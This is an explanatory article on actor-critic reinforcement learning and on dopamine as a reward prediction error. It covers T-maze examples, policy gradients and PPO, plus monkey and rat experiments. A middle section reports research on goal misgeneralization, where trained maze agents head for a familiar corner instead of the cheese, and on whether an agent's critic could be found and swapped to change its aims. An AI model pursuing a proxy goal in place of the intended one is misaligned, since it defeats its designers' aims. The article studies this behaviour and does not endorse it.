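# Actor-critic separation of value estimation and policy in brains and reinforcement learning

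## Reward, value and policy

Actor-critic methods are designs for systems that learn by trial and error using two components. The critic learns to estimate how much reward lies ahead, and the actor uses those estimates to improve its rule for choosing actions. The design comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions that collect numerical reward over time. In the mid-1990s, theorists adopted it as a model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and of dopamine, a chemical messenger that reaches them in large amounts. AI safety researchers also care about the critic because a component that scores situations looks like a place where one might find out an agent's aims or change them.

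### A maze with food at one exit

A rat enters a T-shaped maze at the foot of the T, walks north to a junction, and turns right into the east arm or left into the west arm. Each arm ends in an exit, and leaving by either exit ends the run. Only the east exit has food. A computer program that moves a dot through a drawing of this maze faces the same problem, and the definitions below apply to both. They follow *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018).

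The **state**, *s*, is the learner's situation at a given step, which here is the foot, the junction, the east arm or the west arm. An **action**, *a*, is something it can do there. At the junction the rat has two actions, and everywhere else it can only walk on. A state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next. If the experimenter moved the food to the other exit every night, the state would also have to include where the food was yesterday.

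The **reward**, *r*, is a number that the learner receives after each action. Here it is 1 when the rat reaches the food and 0 for every other step. Sutton and Barto treat the reward as external to the agent, even when the animal's own body computes it, because the agent cannot change it at will. By that convention, the circuits that register taste and hunger are part of the rat's environment.

The **return**, *G*, is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with a discount on later ones:

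Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a rat that sets out from the foot and turns east collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. The return is 0.9 from the junction and 1 from the east arm. A rat that turns west has a return of 0. Each return is the next reward plus the discounted next return, Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, and most of the learning methods in the field use this relation.

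Discounting gives a learner a reason to reach a reward sooner. Sutton and Barto pose the puzzle of a robot that receives +1 for escaping from a maze, with no discount, and never gets any better at escaping. Its total reward is the same whether it escapes directly or after an hour of wandering. A designer can fix this by giving a reward of −1 for every step, or by discounting. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a corridor of three squares with an exit at each end, one of which gives a reward of 1. At γ = 0, only the last step before the reward has any value, because the learner ignores all but the immediate reward. At γ = 1, stepping away from the reward from the middle square is worth 1, the same as stepping towards it, because the learner can always turn round. At γ = 0.9, the step towards the reward is worth 0.9 and the step away is worth 0.729, so the learner prefers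 the shorter path.

A **policy**, π, gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). An untrained rat might in effect toss a coin at the junction, so that π(east|junction) = 0.5. Once there is a policy, one can ask how well it does from a given point. The **value function** V is the expected return from a state when the learner follows the policy from there on, and Q is the expected return when the learner first takes a particular action and follows the policy afterwards:

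Vπ(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Qπ(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

E stands for the average over many runs. The **advantage**, Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s), is how much better an action is than what the policy achieves on average in that state. The numbers at the junction of the T-maze are as follows, for the coin-tossing rat and for a practised rat that turns east nine times in ten.

| At the junction, γ = 0.9 | Turns east 50% of the time | Turns east 90% of the time |
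|---|---|---|
| Q(east) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Q(west) | 0 | 0 |
| V | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Advantage of east | +0.45 | +0.09 |
| Advantage of west | −0.45 | −0.81 |

The maze and the food are the same in both columns, but V nearly doubles because value depends on the learner's future actions. Turning east is as good as before, but its advantage falls to a fifth of what it was. Advantage compares an action with what the learner usually does, and a rat that already turns east nearly every time gains little from doing so once more. The advantages in a state, weighted by the policy's probabilities, always average zero (0.9 × 0.09 − 0.1 × 0.81 = 0).

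Someone who knows the maze can calculate these true values, but the learner has only estimates. For example, if the coin-tossing rat happens to turn east on seven of its first ten runs, its average return from the junction is 0.63, although the true value is 0.45. A critic is a component that learns such estimates from experience.

### Four things that can come apart

When people talk about what an animal or a program "wants", they may mean the reward signal, the learned estimate of future reward, the policy, or the goal that its behaviour shows in new situations. These are easy to confuse because, for a well-trained rat in an unchanging maze, all four indicate the same direction.

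Reward and estimate are the easiest to tell apart. The reward at the junction is 0, while a practised rat's estimate there is high. If the experimenter removes the food overnight, the reward at the east exit drops to 0 at once, but the estimate falls only gradually, over repeated runs without food. If the experimenter puts food at the west exit, a rat that never turns west will keep estimating that arm's value at 0.

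An estimate is not a policy either. Murphy points out that it is not clear how to get a policy from V alone. To use its estimates, a rat that knows the east arm is worth 1 and the west arm 0 must also know which turn leads to which arm, or have learned Q, which assigns values to the turns themselves. Even with perfect estimates, a rat might keep choosing turns at random. Another rat could collect all the food by turning right on every run, without estimating any values.

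The goal is the hardest of the four to define, partly because the literature uses the word in two ways. The first defines a goal by the reward. Sutton and Barto hypothesise that what we mean by goals and purposes is the maximisation of expected cumulative reward. By this definition, a learner in the T-maze has food as its goal whatever it does. The second defines a goal by behaviour, as the outcome that an agent competently brings about, including in situations unlike its training. Only the second definition allows us to ask whether a trained agent pursues what it was trained to pursue.

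Three rats can each learn to run to the east exit of a T-maze in a different way. The first follows the smell of food, the second heads for the east side of the room, and the third turns right at the junction. As long as the maze stays the same, they take the same actions and earn the same returns, so they have the same policy and the same values for every state they encounter. If the food is moved to the west exit, the first rat goes west and the other two still go east. If the food stays in the east but the rats start from a new fourth arm at the top of the T, the first two turn left and reach the east exit, while the third turns right as usual and ends up in the west. In the behavioural sense, the first two rats have goals, though different ones, while the third has a routine that used to take it to the east exit.

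Psychologists have run the second of these tests on rats, using a plus-shaped maze that *Place vs. Response Learning* traces to Edward Tolman's laboratory. In a later version, which *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* describes, rats learned to find food in one arm, always from the same starting arm. On days 8 and 16, the experimenters started them from the opposite arm. They classed a rat that ran to the old location as a place learner and a rat that repeated the old turn as a response learner. Normal rats shifted towards repeating the turn as training went on, even though the reward and the maze stayed the same. The training runs could not have revealed this shift, because both strategies lead to the same arm from the usual start.

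The first test has a counterpart in machine learning. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the idea to Evan Hubinger in 2019. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to steer a mouse through randomly generated mazes, with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they then put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and ran to the corner. Varying the cheese's position over a larger region during training helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Features other than position can also mislead an agent. In another maze, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line. When the agent later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

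Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization* and distinguish it from incompetence, because the agent still finds its way through unfamiliar mazes, but to the wrong place. Their formal criterion compares two explanations of the agent's path, one in which the agent optimises some reward function from a range of candidates and one in which it follows an arbitrary policy with no aim. If the first makes the observed paths more probable, and the agent still scores badly on the reward it was trained on, then it is pursuing the wrong goal. The criterion does not identify that goal. Langosco and colleagues concede that other objectives might explain the same behaviour, so "the upper right corner" is a hypothesis that fits the paths, like "the east side of the room" for the second rat.

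An agent may also have no single goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network of 3.5 million parameters trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top right five-by-five block. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network heads for the corner in some mazes and for the cheese in others. The paper concludes that the network has several goals and that context determines which one prevails. That interpretation seems right, though it makes "the agent's goal" less precise than most discussions assume.

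Alexander Turner argues in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward works during training by strengthening whatever computations led up to it. On this account, reward for picking up rubbish builds circuits for recognising and seeking rubbish, and Turner expects that the finished agent will not primarily value the reward signal itself. The essayist Gwern has objected that reward *is* the target for a broad range of algorithms, and the dispute prompted the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*. The maze results show that training on a reward does not guarantee an agent that pursues it, but they do not show whether some other training run might produce an agent that cares about the reward signal for its own sake.

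### The striatum and its dopamine supply

The striatum is the main input structure of the basal ganglia and receives signals from most of the cerebral cortex. Its larger upper part, the dorsal striatum, consists in primates of most of the caudate nucleus and the putamen, which in mice form a single mass called the caudoputamen. Its smaller lower part, the ventral striatum, includes the nucleus accumbens. According to *Morphological changes of glutamatergic synapses in animal models of Parkinson's disease*, the dorsal striatum receives input from cortical areas for sensation, movement and association, while the ventral striatum receives its main input from the hippocampus, the amygdala and the medial prefrontal cortex, which deal with memory, emotion and motivation.

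Dopamine reaches the striatum from two neighbouring areas of the midbrain. Neurons in the ventral tegmental area project mainly to the ventral striatum, and neurons in the substantia nigra mainly to the dorsal striatum. The principal neurons of the striatum receive the strongest dopamine input of any in the brain, according to *Basal ganglia*, a chapter of the online textbook Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, and brief bursts and dips of dopamine change the strength of the connections onto them. One influential proposal makes the ventral striatum the critic and the dorsal striatum the actor, but the two pathways are not fully separate. *Diversity matters*, a review of midbrain dopamine neurons, describes ventral tegmental fibres that also reach the associative part of the dorsal striatum. That part projects back to the substantia nigra, which supplies the dorsal striatum, so signals can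 spiral from the ventral striatum to the dorsal striatum.

Two questions remain. Do brains and artificial learners keep evaluation and action selection separate? Where they do, can anyone identify the evaluative part and replace it so that the agent pursues something else? Showing that the two are separate would not answer the second question. If a critic is trained only with food in the east, its value estimate is ambiguous in the same way as the behavior of the three rats. Its high estimate at the junction may depend on the smell of food or on the side of the room, and nothing in training forces the critic and the actor to depend on the same cue.

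## How the critic trains the actor

### A program that balanced a pole

The actor-critic design took its modern form in a program that learned to balance a simulated pole hinged to a cart. Barto, Sutton and Anderson described the program in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (1983). At every step, it pushed the cart left or right with a fixed force. The reward was −1 when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart hit the end of its track, and 0 at all other times.

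An earlier program for the same task, Michie and Chambers's BOXES, divided situations into boxes according to the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. In each box it kept whichever push had led to longer survival. Politis and Licata (1983), in *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars*, point out that the program learns only when it fails, so it learns more slowly as it improves. Also, if the pole falls after ten thousand steps, the failure signal, a single −1, does not show which push was the mistake.

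Barto, Sutton and Anderson kept the boxes but used two learning elements. The associative search element is the actor. It holds a weight for each box, adds random noise to the weight of the current box, and pushes right or left depending on the sign of the sum. The adaptive critic element is the critic. It holds a prediction *p* for each box and combines the predictions with the reward into a new signal:

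r̂ₜ = rₜ + γpₜ − pₜ₋₁

Since the only reward in this task is negative, the predictions become negative too, and they are lowest in the boxes from which the pole usually falls. Suppose a push takes the pole from a box with a prediction of −0.8 to one with a prediction of −0.3. With γ = 0.9, r̂ is −0.27 + 0.8 = 0.53, although the reward is 0. The actor therefore gets feedback throughout the run, not only at the end.

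The new signal also shifts blame for a failure to an earlier push. When the pole falls, there is no next prediction, so r̂ is −1 − pₜ₋₁. If the prediction for the last box has already dropped to −1, r̂ is 0, and the last push, which could not have saved the pole, is not penalized. The push that led into that box receives the negative signal instead.

Both elements learn from the error r̂. Each keeps a fading trace of recent use for every box, so one error adjusts several recent boxes at once. The critic's trace records only that the pole was in the box, while the actor's also records which way the program pushed. A positive r̂ raises the critic's predictions for the recent boxes and makes the actor more likely to repeat its recent pushes in them.

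Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal, in *Learning by State Recurrence Detection*, ran the system ten times with its critic and ten times without. After 100 trials, the actor alone kept the pole up for an average of 1,578 steps, and the actor with the critic for 131,297. Without the critic, averages for the last ten trials ranged from 607 to 15,459 steps, but even the highest was less than an eighth of the figure with the critic. Rosen and colleagues also found a way to deal with rare feedback without a critic or any other learned prediction. They gave the actor a small reward for returning to a box it had already visited, with more for a quicker return, and it kept the pole up for over 400,000 steps. This works because a balanced pole rocks back and forth through the same boxes, but in the T-maze the same method would reward a rat for walking in circles.

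Politis and Licata could not reproduce the original set-up exactly. After they corrected an error in the University of Massachusetts program, the pole hit its limits within a single time step. They then replaced the quarter-metre pole with a ten-metre one, and the learner passed ten thousand steps in its 28th trial.

### One error, two updates

In the notation of value functions, the critic's signal is the **reward prediction error**:

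δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here *s* is the state the learner has just left, *s′* is the state it has entered, and *r* is the reward it received during the move. If *s′* ends the run, V(s′) is 0. In the mid-1990s, theorists proposed that dopamine neurons signal this kind of error.

The simplest actor-critic learner uses δ twice. The critic corrects its estimate for the state it has left, and the actor changes its preference *h* for the action it took there:

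V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

h(s, a) ← h(s, a) + βδ

The step sizes α and β set how far each moves. The softmax rule turns preferences into probabilities by making π(a|s) proportional to e raised to the power h(s, a).

In one example, a learner takes an action in state s₀, arrives in s₁ without reward, and then receives a reward of 1, which ends the episode. γ is 0.9, both step sizes are 0.5, all values and preferences start at 0, and the learner happens to choose the same action in s₀ in every episode.

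| Episode | Error on entering s₁ | Error at the reward | V(s₀) afterwards | V(s₁) afterwards | Preference for the action in s₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.875 | 0.45 |

In the first episode, the critic does not predict the reward, and only the estimate for s₁ rises. In the second, the learner enters s₁, which the critic now values at 0.5, so the error is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. That error strengthens the action in s₀, even though no reward has ever directly followed it. In the third episode, the error on entering s₁ is 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225, again 0.45. The error at the reward halves each time because the critic predicts more of the reward. With enough repetition, both errors go to zero, V(s₁) approaches 1 and V(s₀) approaches 0.9.

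The value of s₀ and the preference for the action are different quantities. They are equal throughout the table because both start at 0, have the same step size, and receive the same errors. If the learner tried a second action in s₀ that led to no reward, V(s₀) and the preference for the second action would fall, but the preference for the first would not change.

The actor receives the reward only through δ. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, describes this as turning a strategic objective into a tactical one. The actor only repeats actions that bring an immediate positive δ, so it learns to maximise long-term reward only if the critic's predictions are good.

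In *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, Barto, Sutton and Watkins explain how the critic can learn from its own estimates. The ideal target for V(s) is the full return, but that may take forever to arrive. Using only the first reward would leave out the rest of the return. V(s′) estimates the missing part, so the critic can use r + γV(s′) in place of the full return. Using one estimate as part of the target for another is called **bootstrapping**.

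The target improves on the current estimates even when they are poor. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* that replacing every state's value with the average of r + γV(s′) under a fixed policy multiplies the largest error across states by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce that error to less than 1% of its original size. The proof assumes exact averages and a separate value for every state, neither of which a neural network critic has.

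Sutton named this family of methods *temporal-difference learning* in 1988 and traced its earliest well-known use to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which adjusted its evaluation of each position based on the next one.

### Learning a policy from returns alone

An actor can also learn without a critic. In the example above, a learner that waited until the end of the first episode would have seen a return of 0.9 from s₀ and could have strengthened its action immediately, whereas the actor-critic learner needed a second episode. Waiting works less well when returns are noisy, and the *policy gradient* shows how a critic helps.

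Let θ stand for the actor's adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and let J(θ) be the expected return. A run τ is a sequence of states and actions with probability P(τ) and return G(τ), so that

J(θ) = Σ P(τ) G(τ)

with the sum over all possible runs. The learner wants the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change of θ raises J fastest. Since ∇ log P = ∇P / P, one can write

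∇J = Σ G(τ) ∇P(τ) = Σ P(τ) G(τ) ∇log P(τ) = E[G(τ) ∇log P(τ)]

The probability of a run is a product of the actor's choices, π(a|s), and the environment's responses. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ. What remains is

∇J = E[G(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

The learner can estimate this average from its own runs without knowing how the environment works. After each run, it makes every action in that run more likely, in proportion to the return. Ronald Williams published this estimator, called REINFORCE, in 1992.

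The estimate is correct on average but noisy, because every action in a run gets the same credit, even a good action in an unlucky run. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under mild assumptions, when runs end in a single reward between 0 and 1, the upper bound on the estimate's variance grows in proportion to the number of actions.

### Why a baseline leaves the direction unchanged

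One way to reduce the noise is to subtract a **baseline** b(s) from the return before using it. The baseline can be any function of the state, so long as it does not depend on the action. In state *s*, it adds −b(s) ∇log π(a|s) to the update, and the average of this term over the actor's choices is zero:

E[b(s) ∇log π(a|s)] = b(s) Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

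The second step uses ∇log π = ∇π / π again. The last two steps hold because the probabilities always sum to 1, whatever the value of θ, and the gradient of a constant is zero. The same argument allows the learner to leave out rewards that came before an action. Those rewards are already fixed when the actor chooses, so they act as a baseline. Each action's weight is then the return that follows it, Gₜ, minus b(sₜ). (A discounted objective strictly requires a further factor of γᵗ, which most programs omit.)

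We can check this with the rat at the junction of the T-maze, which turns east or west with equal probability. Turning east has a return of 0.9, and turning west has a return of 0. If θ is the rat's preference for east over west, ∇log π is 0.5 after a turn east and −0.5 after a turn west.

| Baseline | Update after turning east | Update after turning west | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.45 | 0 | +0.225 |
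| 0.45, the true V | +0.225 | +0.225 | +0.225 |
| 10, far too high | −4.55 | +5 | +0.225 |

If the baseline is the true value, the rat learns the same amount from either turn and the noise disappears. If the baseline is wildly wrong, single updates are twenty times too large and half of them point the wrong way, but their average is still correct. A critic that serves only as a baseline can slow the actor's learning without biasing its expected direction.

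The true value is not always the baseline that makes the updates vary least, though. For the practised rat, which turns east nine times in ten, V is 0.81. The updates are then 0.009 after east and 0.729 after the rare turn west, compared with 0.09 and 0 without a baseline. The average is 0.081 in both cases, but the spread is eight times as large with the baseline. People use V because it is easy to learn and usually reduces the spread, especially when all the returns in a state share a large common part.

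### Trading noise against the critic's errors

To reduce the noise further, the learner can let the critic estimate the later part of the return, weighting each action by δ instead of Gₜ − V(sₜ). If V is exact, the average of δ after action *a* in state *s* is the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), so the direction is still right. Errors in V can make it wrong. Suppose the critic mistakenly values both arms of the T-maze at 1. The two turns then produce the same δ, and the actor gets no information about which is better until the critic's values are corrected. If the critic instead values the west arm above the east arm, the actor learns to turn west.

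Because of this difference, Sutton and Barto reserve the word "critic" for a value function that bootstraps. *Being Actor-Critic*, a set of lecture slides, quotes their reason: "only through bootstrapping do we introduce bias". Many other authors, including Wei and colleagues, also use the word for a value function that is only a baseline.

Between the two extremes lies a whole range. The learner can count *k* actual rewards and then use the critic's estimate for the rest, which gives a *k*-step advantage. *Generalized advantage estimation*, introduced by John Schulman and colleagues, mixes these for all *k*, giving each one λ times the weight of the one before. The *k*-step advantage is itself a sum of *k* discounted errors, because the intermediate values cancel in pairs, and the mixture simplifies to

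Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The sum is just the first error at λ = 0 and the full return minus V(sₜ) at λ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline. In the first episode of the worked example, the errors are 0 and then 1, so the advantage of the action in s₀ is 0.9λ. The action gets no credit with λ = 0, 0.45 with λ = 0.5, and the full 0.9 with λ = 1.

A low λ suppresses noise from distant events but relies more on the critic, whose errors then bias the policy update. More data reduces the noise but not the bias. Wei and colleagues describe this using the cosine of the angle between the estimated gradient and the true one. For a batch of B runs, the expected cosine is about c / √(1 + ν/B), where ν measures noise and c measures how closely the average estimate aligns with the true gradient. As B grows, the expected cosine rises towards c but not beyond it.

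They tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using about two million runs of a fixed policy to closely approximate the true gradient. At every checkpoint, the bootstrapped estimators had a lower *c* than an estimator without a critic, and they also had less noise in 66 of 90 comparisons. The estimator that relied most on its critic lost more alignment as training went on. However, the final score of an agent with λ = 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, was within 0.004 of the score of one with light bootstrapping, so light bootstrapping added almost nothing beyond the baseline in those tasks.

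The effect of λ also depends on the length of the run. In a run of 1,000 actions with λ = 0.95, the actual outcome has a weight of 0.95⁹⁹⁹ in the first action's advantage, which is practically zero, so that action's credit depends entirely on the critic's intermediate estimates. This problem arises in language models that write long answers, because each piece of text they generate counts as an action. One remedy is to raise λ as runs get longer. Wei and colleagues did this with three settings, which kept the final outcome's weight to at least 0.00005, 0.14 and 0.51 for runs of any length.

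### Limiting each step

Once a learner has advantages, it would like to use the same batch of runs for several updates, since collecting runs is expensive. But the advantages describe the policy that collected the data, and they become less reliable as the policy changes. *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, deals with this by removing the incentive for large changes. For each action it computes the ratio ρ of the new policy's probability to the old policy's, and maximises the average of

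min[ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â]

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε = 0.2 for the coin-tossing rat. Turning east has an advantage of +0.45, so the objective rises as the probability of east increases from 0.5 to 0.6, where ρ is 1.2, and is flat after that. Turning west has an advantage of −0.45, so the objective rises as the probability of west falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and is flat below 0.4.

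The minimum matters when the policy has moved in the wrong direction. If some other update has raised the probability of west to 0.7, ρ is 1.4, the unclipped term is −0.63 and the clipped term is −0.54. The objective takes the lower, unclipped term, which still depends on ρ, so the learner can undo the mistake. Clipping restrains the policy only weakly, because updates for other states can still push the probabilities outside the range. It also limits how far one batch of wrong advantages can move the policy, but doesn't correct them.

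Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains its critic alongside the actor by reducing the squared difference between the critic's value estimate, V(s), and a target return. Early work on training language models from human feedback mainly used PPO. Many developers later replaced it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic and compares several answers to the same prompt.

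### Why the critic must learn faster

The correct values change with the policy, which makes them harder for the critic to estimate. After the rat has practised, a slow critic's estimate for the junction may still be 0.45, the correct value when the rat chose at random, instead of 0.81.

Suppose the foot of the maze also has a side door with a crumb worth 0.5 behind it, and taking the crumb ends the run. For the practised rat, walking on to the junction is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so it should ignore the crumb. With the outdated estimate, walking on appears to be worth only 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405, so the actor learns to take the crumb. The rat then reaches the junction less often, which gives the critic fewer chances to correct its estimate.

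Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999), in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, run the actor and critic on different time scales. The critic learns by temporal differences, using a weighted sum of features, and the actor follows an approximate gradient from the critic. Both step sizes shrink over time, but the actor's must shrink faster, so that the ratio of its step size to the critic's goes to zero. For example, after *k* updates the critic's step size could be 1/k⁰·⁶ and the actor's 1/k⁰·⁹. The actor's step size is then about an eighth of the critic's after a thousand updates, and about a sixtieth after a million. The policy hardly changes while the critic settles, so the critic is in effect estimating the values of a fixed policy.

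Under this condition the actor approaches a point where small changes to the policy bring little or no improvement, though that point may be far from the best policy. Konda and Tsitsiklis also show that the critic's features should span a space that depends on how the actor is parameterised, so the features change with the actor's parameters. A critic can therefore give the actor a correct gradient without representing the value of every action accurately.

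Modern systems follow the condition only loosely. They usually keep a roughly constant ratio between the two learning rates, which the proof does not cover, and the proof does not apply to neural networks either. Wei and colleagues set the critic's learning rate at 2.5 to 5 times the actor's, and in their language-model experiments they started training the critic before the actor.

### Four routes from value to behaviour

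So far the value estimate has affected behaviour as a baseline and through bootstrapped advantages. In both cases, the actor tries an action and the critic helps score the result. Two other designs use the critic more directly.

The first method suits actions that vary continuously, such as the angle of a steering wheel. The critic learns Q(s, a), and the actor shifts its action slightly in the direction that raises Q. Suppose the critic's estimate in some state is Q = 1 − (a − 0.3)², and the actor currently chooses a = 0. The slope of Q there is +0.6, so the actor shifts its output upwards, towards 0.3, without trying the new action first. Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) does this with an actor that outputs a single action. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) uses a random policy and adds a bonus for keeping it varied. Since the actor is trained to raise the critic's estimate, it tends to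 find actions that the critic overrates. SAC reduces this problem by training two critics and using the lower estimate.

In the remaining design, the agent uses its value estimates when it chooses an action. Q-learning has no separate actor. It moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state s′, and it picks the action with the highest Q, apart from some random exploration. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, has a network with two outputs, a policy and a value. Before each move it searches a tree of possible continuations, using the policy to select promising moves and the value to score the positions it reaches. It then plays the move the search examined most often. MuZero works similarly, but searches with a learned model of the game instead of the rules.

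| How the value estimate reaches behaviour | Examples | Effect of errors in the estimate | Is the critic needed after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a baseline only | REINFORCE with a baseline; PPO with λ = 1 | More noise, no bias in the expected direction | No |
| Through bootstrapped advantages | The 1983 pole-balancer; PPO with λ below 1 | Can strengthen the wrong actions | No |
| Through the slope of Q with respect to the action | DDPG, SAC | Can draw the actor towards overrated actions | No |
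| By consultation at the moment of choice | Q-learning; tree search in AlphaZero and MuZero | Can change the next choice directly | Yes for Q-learning; yes for the search in AlphaZero and MuZero |

An engineer can delete the critic from a trained PPO or SAC agent without changing the probabilities of its actions. Replacing the critic also has no effect unless training resumes. In Q-learning, however, swapping the values of east and west at the junction makes the rat turn west on its next run.

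AlphaZero's policy output can choose moves without search, though it plays less well that way. During training, it learned to imitate the results of searches that used the value estimates. Removing the value output after training would therefore disable the search, but the policy would keep what it had learned from earlier searches.

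## Dopamine as a reward prediction error

### A burst, a shift and a dip

Around 1990, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from single dopamine neurons in the midbrains of awake monkeys. When a monkey touched a piece of apple or received a drop of fruit juice, most of the neurons fired a short burst. A puff of air to the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth had no such effect. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) argued that these neurons signal the temporal-difference error δ, which trains both the critic and the actor.

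In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get juice. Early in training, the neurons fired just after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, firing fell below its resting rate when the juice would have arrived. This drop came more than a second after the light, when there was nothing for the monkey to see or hear.

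Each of these responses corresponds to a part of δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). In the table, the juice is worth 1, γ is 0.9, and the light comes one step before the juice.

| Event | r | γV(s′) | V(s) | δ | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice without warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Light, after training | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.9 | Burst |
| Juice after the light | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
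| No juice after the light | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Dip |

V(s) is about 0 before the light because the monkey cannot tell when the light will come. The burst at unexpected juice matches the reward term, and the burst at the light matches the value of the new state. The dip when expected juice is omitted matches the subtracted old prediction, with no reward or new value to offset it. A neuron that signalled reward would have kept responding to the juice after the monkey learned to predict it, and one that signalled value would have stayed active from the light until the juice.

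When the juice came half a second early or late, the neurons fired at it again. Their firing also dipped at the usual time when the juice was late, but not when it was early. Taken literally, the model in the 1997 paper predicts a dip in both cases, because it makes a separate prediction for each moment after the light and still predicts juice at the usual time even if it has already come. A learner avoids this mistake if its state changes when the juice arrives. Many later disputes about dopamine also depend on what the modeller counts as a state.

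*Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes a stricter test using two procedures from animal psychology. In *blocking*, an animal first learns that one cue predicts a reward. The experimenter then adds a second cue and gives the same reward. The animal learns little about the second cue because the first already predicts the reward. When the second cue later appears alone, dopamine neurons fire if a reward follows, and their firing does not dip if none comes. In *conditioned inhibition*, the experimenter gives no reward when a new cue accompanies the familiar one, so the new cue comes to predict the absence of reward. The neurons then show no dip when the reward is missing and a strong burst when it arrives. A missing drop of juice therefore produces a dip only if the animal expected the juice.

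In the 1997 data, 55% to 80% of dopamine neurons gave these responses, so the account never covered all of them. The signal is also a single number, which doesn't identify the kind of reward that was better or worse than expected. Schultz and colleagues warned that an animal learning from this signal alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

They suggested that the error could both improve the animal's predictions and shape its actions, as in an actor-critic learner. They also described a way to use the error without a learned policy, in which the animal continues its current action while δ is positive and otherwise switches to a random one. A model with this rule reproduced how bees forage on flowers with variable amounts of nectar.

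### Producing the error artificially

Recordings show that dopamine activity resembles a prediction error, but the resemblance might be a by-product of learning that happens elsewhere. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested this in a blocking experiment by triggering a burst of dopamine activity when the neurons would normally stay quiet. The rats' dopamine neurons carried a light-sensitive channel, so laser pulses through an implanted fibre made the neurons fire.

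The rats first had 14 or 15 sessions in which a 30-second sound meant that they could get sugar water by entering a port in the wall. For the next four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound and the rats received the same sugar water. One group received a second of laser pulses with each delivery of sugar water. One control group received the same pulses but lacked the light-sensitive channel, and another had the channel but received the pulses between trials. A day later, the experimenters presented the flashing light without the sound, sugar water or laser.

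At the first test presentation, rats that had received the well-timed bursts spent more of the light's duration in the port than either control group. They had learned about the light, which blocking would normally have prevented. The effect was short-lived. Averaged over all three test presentations, the difference between the groups just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). This may be because each presentation without sugar water also taught the rats that sugar water no longer followed the light.

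Steinberg and colleagues then tried to cancel the dip in dopamine activity that occurs when a reward is worse than expected. They trained rats to expect sugar water after a sound, then gave them plain water or nothing. Rats whose dopamine neurons were activated by laser pulses at the time of the expected reward went to the port less than before, but more than the controls did. Some of this difference remained the next day, when the laser was off.

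The rats in these comparisons received the same cues and the same liquid, and differed only in whether and when their dopamine neurons fired, a contrast that recordings cannot provide. In a separate test, rats showed no preference for a flavour that had come with laser pulses, so the bursts did not work by making the sugar water taste better. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* reports that monkeys' dopamine neurons came to respond more strongly to a picture followed by juice plus stimulation than to one followed by juice alone, and that the animals preferred the picture paired with stimulation within 20 to 25 repetitions.

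A well-timed burst is sufficient to cause learning, but the rats may not have learned to value the cue itself. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers stimulated rats' dopamine neurons during learning. The rats associated the cues with whatever came next, whether a reward or another neutral cue, but the cues did not gain value of their own. Steinberg's result fits this reading too, since a rat that has learned only that the light means sugar water will also go to the port.

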